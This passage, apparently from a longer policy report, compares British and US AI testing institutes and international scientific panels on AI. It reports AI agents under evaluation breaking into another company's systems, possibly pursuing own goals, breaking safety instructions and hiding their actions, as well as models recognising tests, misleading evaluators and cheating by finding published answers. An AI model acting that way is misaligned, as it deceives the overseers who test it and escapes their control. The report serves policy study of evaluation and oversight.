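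The British institute and the US centre each began as the AI Safety Institute and dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Neither was established by law, and neither has any power over companies. Yet by late 2026 the British institute had several times as much money as the US centre, which had no permanent director and had reportedly stopped publishing its research.

### From agreement to report

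An institute's work on a model usually begins with a voluntary agreement in which the developer promises access, often before release, and the institute promises to protect the company's secrets. The US centre made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements covered major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting of the results.

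The developer then gives the institute a version of the model to test. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it alone would reveal little about what the model could do without safeguards. The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST (2026) reported in May that developers frequently give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none. Tests on such a model indicate what a criminal could do after getting past the safeguards, and testers can use the public version to gauge how hard that would be.

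The tests vary with the danger being assessed. Biologists may write questions about laboratory problems that textbooks do not answer, then judge whether the model's replies would help a beginner. To test hacking ability, testers may give the model a practice network and a file to steal. Other testers write prompts to try to get the public version to answer requests it would normally refuse.

A model that fails such a test may still be dangerous. Suppose it tries ten times to break into a practice network and fails every time. Its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about once in twenty. After 300 straight failures, the upper limit by the same reasoning would be about 1%. Even then, an attacker who could try 100 times would have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An institute that has a model for only a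 few days may therefore reach much weaker conclusions than one that has it for a month.

Results can also make an AI agent look more capable than it is. An agent with internet access, for example, may find a published answer instead of solving the problem. The US centre's research blog has a post on this kind of cheating.

Finally, the institute reports its findings, usually to the developer first so that it can fix weaknesses before release. Other agencies may also take part. The US centre, for example, convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts who comment on evaluations and sometimes join them. The institute may also publish a report, which normally leaves out details that would help an attacker. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results.

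### What an institute cannot compel

Neither institute can make a developer sign an agreement, hand over a particular version of a model or wait for the tests to finish. If the testers find a serious problem, the developer can release the model anyway. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not yet given the British institute the early access they had promised at Bletchley.

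In the United States, government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards, as the Associated Press notes in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Carmakers must meet those standards, whereas AI developers can opt out of testing, and those that expect the worst results have the most reason to do so.

Companies still have reasons to cooperate. They get free work from specialists, some of whom know classified weapons information that companies are not allowed to have, and a government test makes their safety claims more believable. But when a test depends on a company's consent, the company can limit how thorough it is.

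### The British institute

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no Act of its own, so a minister could close or reorganise it without asking parliament. It stayed open when the government changed from Conservative to Labour in July 2024.

In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The change narrowed the institute's stated purpose, but the institute kept its work on dangerous abilities and on whether people could lose control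 of AI systems.

The British institute has given its budget as £66 million a year. Two comparisons with the US centre are consistent with that figure, since both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The Associated Press puts the US centre's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from mid-2026, adds half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, for a US total of about $15 million, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. In 2025 the British institute said it had more than 100 technical staff.

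Much of its published work helps others test models. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software that companies and other governments can use to run evaluations. It also started the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems under human control. It runs the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*.

Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 brought together results from two years of testing more than 30 models. The testers found that models were improving quickly at hacking and at answering questions about biology and chemistry. They got round the safeguards of every system they tested, though this took much longer with some newer models. Reporting trends across many models lets the public see how fast a danger is growing without explaining how to exploit it, but it also makes it harder for readers to hold any one company to account.

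The British institute's findings on individual models often appear in the safety documents that developers publish at release. Transformer noted that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by the US centre. This is good evidence that companies use the British tests, but weaker evidence that the US centre found nothing, because it may have reported privately to the companies or to other agencies.

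Transformer also credits the British institute with more influence inside government, through its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the institute took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

### The US centre under new management

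The Commerce Department created the American institute at President Biden's direction. After President Trump took office in January 2025, the institute narrowly escaped large staff cuts and had no part in that year's Paris summit on AI, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The name in that headline came from a draft press release of May 2025. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

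Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). But the centre stayed inside NIST and continued to test models. Its new remit gave more weight to comparing American and Chinese AI. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of a newer DeepSeek model.

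Its leadership was less settled. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, then replaced Burns within days. The department said it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still being taken on (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer reported that the White House had intervened four days after Burns started, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The new director was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term.

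The centre briefly seemed to be gaining importance. On 5 May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, however, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

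### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA would use the results to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. These partners would get early access so they could strengthen their defences. Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create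 a licence or compulsory approval for new models.

The order gave the US centre no task of its own. The agencies in charge had to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they designed the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST when deciding whether a model is covered. A draft from May did not include the commerce secretary at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. That draft also allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

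It makes sense to involve the NSA because it knows which weaknesses hostile states exploit and can test a model against secret methods that a civilian laboratory would never see. But the order's tests cover only hacking, while the US centre also examines biological and chemical dangers. A model that was poor at hacking but unusually helpful to someone growing a pathogen would not meet the order's definition.

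The Congressional Research Service pointed to further weaknesses. Developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find a problem. The order also provided no new money. Collecting sensitive details about many models in government systems would give spies and criminals an attractive target.

### The halt on publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. The centre would go on testing models for the government. Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's report.

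The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. This is a serious reason to withhold some findings, because attackers who read that a model can break into a certain kind of system learn which model to use and what to try. But it does not justify withholding everything, since an institute can publish a general result and keep the method secret, as the British institute does.

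Some officials also objected that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Ted Budd, a senator from the president's Republican Party, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the centre continue its work and publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He was thus defending publication as a way to compete with China, a goal the administration shares.

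The halt was only partial. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or relaxed the instruction for a time. If they exempted Chinese models, the public would have government findings about foreign models but not about the American ones that most Americans use. In November, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

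### A vacancy, a new name and a move towards the White House

Fall resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on 20 July (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Neither Fall nor the department publicly gave a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*) and still held both jobs in November.

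The centre's second change of name followed from an order Trump signed on 29 September, which told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, reports and websites. The legal definition stayed the same, so the order did not mean that officials thought machines had surpassed people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). NIST updated its general page on the subject the next day. By 12 October news reports were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the exact day of the change is unclear. Some other agencies were still using the old term in December, according to Giella (2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

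On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its account, relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), suggests the White House had been involved for some time. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

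In October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. The centre then had an acting director at NIST, a parent department, two White House officials who reportedly shared its management, and Clayton as coordinator above them.

### Coordination or control?

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. The centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. Events earlier in the year support this. When the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the centre had tested one of the models only days before, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Yet according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet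 members and business leaders, and the tests seem to have had little influence on it. The centre also had only a marginal role when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

Testers who work beside decision makers are more likely to be heard. Some people told the Associated Press that the arrangement could also bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Critics fear that the White House could change or tone down findings to suit its politics or the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the public should be able to rely on nonpartisan experts. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but few reports are published, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did. The informal reporting line also makes it harder for Congress to find out who told the centre to drop a test, because each of several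 offices can point to another.

The two arguments concern different parts of the work. Officials can reasonably ask the centre to test a particular model first or to deliver results before a meeting, but they have no comparable reason to influence those results. The government could coordinate the work through a few liaison staff at the White House, while NIST chose the methods, determined the findings and wrote the public summaries.

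The centre's findings matter more because little else binds the companies. In September Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By November the administration had not said how it would check whether they were complying.

### The bill to put the centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to give the centre a basis in law. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, later backed the October bill to rebuild OTA. The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, and would still have to appropriate the larger sum each year.

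Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's duties. Roll Call reported that he offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's sources said instead that a House rule capped the authorisation at $20 million and kept larger amendments from being formally introduced. Obernolte may only have argued for an amendment that could not go to a vote. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favoured more money and promised to work on the figure. Obernolte also withdrew a second amendment, which would have lifted a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

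Even $20 million would be less than a quarter of the British budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the centre to use it to do its existing work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". A legal basis might help with recruitment, since a specialist is more likely to leave a well-paid job for a centre that a new minister cannot easily close. It would also fix the centre's name in law. Trump's order to call the Defense Department the Department of War could only add a secondary title, because the department's official name is set by law.

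The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and whether to give it more powers and money. Some members of Congress have discussed the departments of Energy, State and War as alternatives. Energy has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets, while State has more expertise in diplomacy and War has more in military uses. A separate draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license private auditors. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would also override many state AI laws.

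Obernolte's bill had not become law by November, and the centre still had the name the administration had given it and $10 million in funding. If both chambers do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### Powers elsewhere

Several other governments set up AI institutes after the Bletchley summit. Most have powers similar to those of the British and American bodies. The European Union and the state of New York instead gave public offices a role in enforcing a law.

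| Body | Host | Basis | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Science and technology department | Ministerial decision | None; voluntary access |
| US centre | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Executive decision | None; voluntary access |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU AI Act of 2024 | Can demand information, evaluate models and support fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
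| Japan's AI Safety Institute | A government-backed technology agency | Government decision | None; guidance and test methods |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | A state-funded research institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the Act |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | A university research centre | Government designation | None; research and testing |
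| Canada's AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Government decision | None; research |
| New York's office | State financial services department | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents; the state can seek fines |

The EU AI Office is the clearest contrast with the British institute, which cannot compel a developer to let it examine a new model. The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can order a company to provide access and fine it if it refuses. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict the model or take it off the European market. The AI Act set August 2026 as the starting date for these powers, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use them. Companies may also challenge the Commission's decisions in court, which the British institute avoids because it makes no binding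 decisions.

New York's office would rely more on company disclosures than on testing. It can compare a developer's safety plan with the incidents the developer later reports. If a company misjudges a danger in its own tests, the office may learn of it only when something goes wrong.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute works under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It says its concerns include fraud and impersonation, as well as AI systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. According to its page, the US centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. This focus keeps testers away from speculation, but it could also lead them to neglect a danger such as loss of control until someone has demonstrated it.

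Nine national governments and the European Commission formed a network of these bodies, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members compare test methods and have run joint exercises, such as putting the same questions to a model in several languages. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language, and no single institute has testers who speak all the languages involved. In December 2025 the network, too, removed "safety" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator. The network cannot compel its members to share results or companies to cooperate. The US centre's remit now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which is in tension with the network's aim of agreeing on common tests.

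### Law, host department and political backing

Neither the British nor the American institute has a founding law, so legal status cannot explain why they have fared differently. The type of host department does not explain much either. The US Commerce Department has a duty to promote economic growth, which critics say may conflict with safety testing. Britain's technology department also wants the AI industry to grow, yet its institute has continued to publish findings that are awkward for companies.

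Political backing fits the record better. British ministers of both main parties funded a large staff, and senior people at the institute have direct links to the prime minister and the intelligence agencies. The new US administration distrusted a body its predecessor had founded, and Congress gave that body little money. The US centre has supporters in both parties, as the unanimous committee vote showed, but they have not yet won it a larger budget or control over its own reports.

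Another possible explanation is that most of the leading developers are American. A finding by the US centre can affect some of the country's most valuable companies and its competition with China, so presidents and cabinet members have a strong reason to control what the centre publishes. The British institute tests mostly foreign companies' models, so British ministers have less to lose from a damaging report. If Britain had several developers as large as OpenAI, its institute might face similar pressure. Two cases are too few to distinguish this explanation from the difference in political support.

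The British institute is also less secure than its budget suggests. It depends on American companies to send it models, and it would have no legal recourse if they stopped, whether by choice or on the US government's orders. A future government could cut its funding in a single budget. Parliament could give it a legal right of access to models sold in Britain, though a developer might then release its newest models there later than elsewhere.

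The value of a law on the US centre would depend on what Congress put in it. A fixed term would make it harder to remove a director after four days. Requiring officials to publish a summary of every evaluation, except for details that could help an attacker, would force them to justify each omission. A law that only confirmed the centre's existence would not have prevented Burns's removal or the halt on publishing.

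## International scientific panels, from climate change to AI

A government may distrust test results from another country's AI institute, especially if the two countries compete. International scientific panels try to avoid this by having experts from many countries assess the evidence together. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. Its unpaid authors assess published research, and the panel does no research of its own.

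### How the climate panel works

The IPCC produces each major report in four steps:

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected bureau of scientists chooses among them.
3. Outside experts review the authors' first draft, then experts and governments review a second. The authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers.
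4. Government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They decide by consensus, but the authors can reject a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. The delegates then accept the chapters as a whole, without debating each sentence.

For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors drew on about 14,000 studies and answered more than 78,000 comments. The authors also have to use standard terms to state how sure they are. "Likely", for instance, means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%.

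The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, uses a similar procedure. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES cycle about three, according to Oweke's 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

### What the delay buys

A long review process makes mistakes less common and easier to trace. The IPCC's 2007 report stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors left it in. Because the IPCC had kept the reviewers' comments, an outside inquiry in 2010 could find out how the error survived and recommend stricter handling of objections.

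Government approval makes a summary hard for ministers to dismiss, because their own delegates accepted it sentence by sentence. But delegates can also remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut charts and text that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some governments feared the effect on climate negotiations. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

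Most of a full IPCC cycle goes into planning, writing and reviewing several very large reports. Approval accounts for little of the delay, since the final session usually lasts a week or two. A single report can take less time than a full cycle. Governments approved the outline of the special report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2016 and its summary two years later.

The climate panel can work at this pace because its main findings change slowly. In 2013 it estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, the same range that an American panel had given in 1979. Findings about AI go out of date much sooner. The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. It also cited a study in which the length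 of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

That trend allows a rough estimate of how outdated an AI report would be under each timetable. If a report is fully up to date when it appears and readers rely on it until the next one, its average age while in use is half the interval between editions.

| Interval between reports | Average age in use | Growth in task length since publication, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
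|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 3.5 years | 64 times | About 1,450 times |
| 3 years | 1.5 years | About 6 times | About 23 times |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |

The trend may not last for seven years, and task length is only one measure of what AI can do. But even with a yearly report, newer systems would already have surpassed the ones it described by the time the average reader saw it.

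### The International AI Safety Report

The first attempt at a faster design began outside the UN. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments backed a report on the science of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. It is led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them, but makes no policy recommendations. About thirty governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate advisers who comment on drafts. Bengio and the writers decide the final text, and no government can veto any part of it.

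An interim version of the International AI Safety Report appeared in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley Park summit, and the first full edition in January 2025. The writers finished the full edition in early December 2024, so its main text missed an important result announced before publication. OpenAI's o3 model did much better on difficult reasoning tests, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note about it. The team issued two short updates in autumn 2025 and a second full edition in February 2026.

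The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts, which is more honest than an artificial compromise. On whether people could lose control of AI, the 2025 edition reported that "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", while others thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention (passage reprinted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*). But the report does not tell a minister how many experts hold each view or whose evidence is better, which the IPCC at least tries to convey with its likelihood terms.

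The 2026 edition found that models had become better at telling when they were being tested, which makes pre-release tests less reliable. It also reported that several developers had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. At a session on the report that February, Bengio named AI agents as a key emerging risk. Agents can now work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and deal with one another, all with less human supervision, according to dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

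### Forty members and a four-page resolution

The UN's panel has a broader mandate and a more formal basis. UN members agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Its terms are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The main ones are:

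- 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from the same country or employer and none from the UN's staff;
- the members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country;
- the panel publishes one summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add thematic briefs when it sees a need;
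- the co-chairs hear governments' views in the Assembly up to twice a year;
- military AI is outside the panel's scope.

The panel presents its yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The same resolution created both bodies, and neither can make rules.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Philippine Inquirer reported that three UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General then proposed a list, which the Assembly approved in February 2026 over American objections. The members include two from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as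 co-chairs.

The military exclusion probably made agreement easier, but it means the panel cannot study how AI helps an army design a pathogen or break into a power grid. The panel can study how AI helps a criminal gang do the same, even though both may use the same model.

### A first report in four months

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released its findings on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. In between, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The UN had planned to present a full annual report in Geneva, but the panel called its work preliminary. In a press release, the panel promised a first comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

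No government approved the text. The members settled on "broad consensus", which means they agree with the findings in general but need not endorse every point. This procedure lets 40 people finish the text quickly, but readers cannot tell which points some members rejected, or how many members rejected them.

The panel warned above all that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing abilities. It also found that few governments can judge those abilities themselves. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and even most advanced economies lack the staff to assess the most capable models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. Another 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument,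 from binding laws to voluntary company codes, but found that few include any measure of whether they work.

The panel drew no general conclusion about employment because the evidence conflicted. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel also found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that nobody yet understands how large the resulting danger is.

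The speed led to small errors in the text. A cross-reference on testing methods points to the wrong section, and the list of sources repeats several papers under different numbers. They do not undermine the findings, but an outside review would probably have caught them. The wording about risk is also less precise than the IPCC's. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without giving a likelihood or a level of confidence.

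### The evidence dilemma

The panel warned that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they must choose between acting on thin evidence and acting too late. It took the phrase from the International AI Safety Report, which it cites.

The idea resembles Collingridge's dilemma about when to control a technology, but puts more weight on evidence. The UN panel adds reasons why knowledge about AI arrives especially late:

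- developers know much more about their models than anyone outside;
- a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training;
- leading models score almost perfectly on many older tests, so these no longer separate a good model from a better one;
- some models can recognise a test and mislead the people running it;
- AI agents use tools and work with other agents, which tests of a single model do not capture.

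The last two problems could persist however long a government waited. With most technologies, evidence of harm builds up as more people use them. But if a model behaves well only while someone is watching, more tests of the same kind may make evaluators more confident without improving their knowledge of the model.

The panel nevertheless called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggested building tests based on realistic tasks, looking inside models for signs of dishonesty, and tracking incidents after release. Each of these requires money or access that companies control. For instance, outside testers can examine a model's internal workings only if the developer gives them access.

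The panel can ease only part of the dilemma. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it can get published findings to ministers sooner, but it cannot run experiments to fill gaps in the evidence. National AI institutes can run those experiments, so the panel depends on what the institutes and the companies are willing to publish.

### Two thematic briefs

Thematic briefs let the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI respond between annual reports. The first appeared on 21 September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that summer. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had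 now occurred together outside a laboratory.

The panel gave two explanations, which call for different remedies. One was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. If that were the only cause, better passwords and stricter isolation of test systems would prevent a repeat. The more worrying explanation was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. In that case, a more capable agent might get around the better defences too. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as evidence that AI would remain controllable. As a starting point, it cited the incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards used in aviation and medicine.

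In February, Bengio had singled out agents as a growing danger. The breach that followed supports the claim that such experts can foresee some problems, but it also shows that their warnings don't always prevent them.

The second brief, published in November, covered how countries can benefit from AI. The panel found that they can do so without building the most capable models, by using existing systems, adapting openly available ones or developing narrow tools for particular tasks (Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026)). The panel also suggested writing safety tests with native speakers, because users can get past a model's protections more easily in some languages with little digital text, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A panel made up only of safety researchers from rich countries might not have chosen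 the brief's subject, although it matters to most UN members.

The brief came out just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados, where Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree on a framework for managing AI's risks within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The panel is meant to supply findings and leave politicians such as Guterres to draw conclusions, but the two roles are hard to keep separate. When the preliminary report came out, Ressa declared that the risks "are too high", which is a judgement about what people should accept. The report called a UN-based forum "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. That may be right, but the finding favours the UN, and the panel is a UN body.

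### Speed against review

The four bodies have made different choices about who controls the text.

| Body | Who chooses the questions | Who approves the text | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, with advice from experts | Governments, line by line for the summary | Six to seven years |
| IPBES | Governments, with advice from experts | Governments, line by line for the summary | About three years |
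| International AI Safety Report | Bengio and the writers, within a remit from governments | Bengio and the writers | About a year, with shorter updates |
| UN panel on AI | The panel, within the Assembly's resolution | The panel, by broad consensus | One year, with briefs in between |

The UN panel saved time mainly by skipping the rounds of outside review, and to a lesser extent by skipping government approval. It planned to consult external experts more widely only after publishing the preliminary report. Oweke adds that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel issued the September brief as an "advance unedited version".

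This trade-off is reasonable for an incident brief. Companies and governments were still deciding how to respond to the breach, and a carefully reviewed account two years later would have come too late for most of those decisions. The trade-off is harder to justify for the annual report, which governments may cite for a year or more. The panel could send the 2027 draft to outside experts for a few weeks, then publish their comments and its answers. This would keep the most useful part of the IPCC's procedure without its delays. The resolution already lets the panel consult such experts informally.

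### Independence against ownership

When governments negotiated the resolution, they argued over how involved they should be in the panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating its members. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented the developing countries' negotiating bloc before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, so this is a first-hand account from one side of the talks.

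The richer countries largely got what they wanted, and the panel can publish findings that line-by-line approval by governments would probably have weakened. American delegates, for example, might have objected to a brief about a leading American company. But a government can more easily ignore a report it has not approved. The panel is also still diplomatic, despite its formal independence. Its preliminary report describes a case of faked phone calls to voters but mentions only "a sitting Head of State", without naming the person or the country.

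Governments also left the panel's procedures undefined. The IPCC and IPBES each have an assembly of member governments that sets rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making. UN members could not agree on such rules for the AI panel, Oweke writes, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's leaders to write and apply the rules themselves. The resolution does not specify how members should settle disagreements, who should review drafts, or what should happen when a member has a conflict of interest. "Broad consensus" answers the first question. The members can design procedures better suited to AI than the IPCC's, but if they write or change a rule during a dispute, the losing side may suspect they did so to get a particular result.

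Conflicts of interest are a concern. Governments on both sides of the negotiations wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, yet Oweke counts four of its 40 members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. Excluding them would have deprived the panel of first-hand knowledge of how companies build and test AI. Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but one well-informed member can strongly influence a technical chapter that few colleagues are able to check. Members must disclose their interests when nominated and keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public, but it does not require the UN to publish members' disclosures. Publishing both would let readers judge possible conflicts for themselves.

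Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance from the panel, because those agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI. Oweke reports that member states did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, and preferred to draw on staff from across the UN. That office still coordinates the secretariat and supplies many of its staff. To protect the panel's independence, the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

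### The Carnegie proposal

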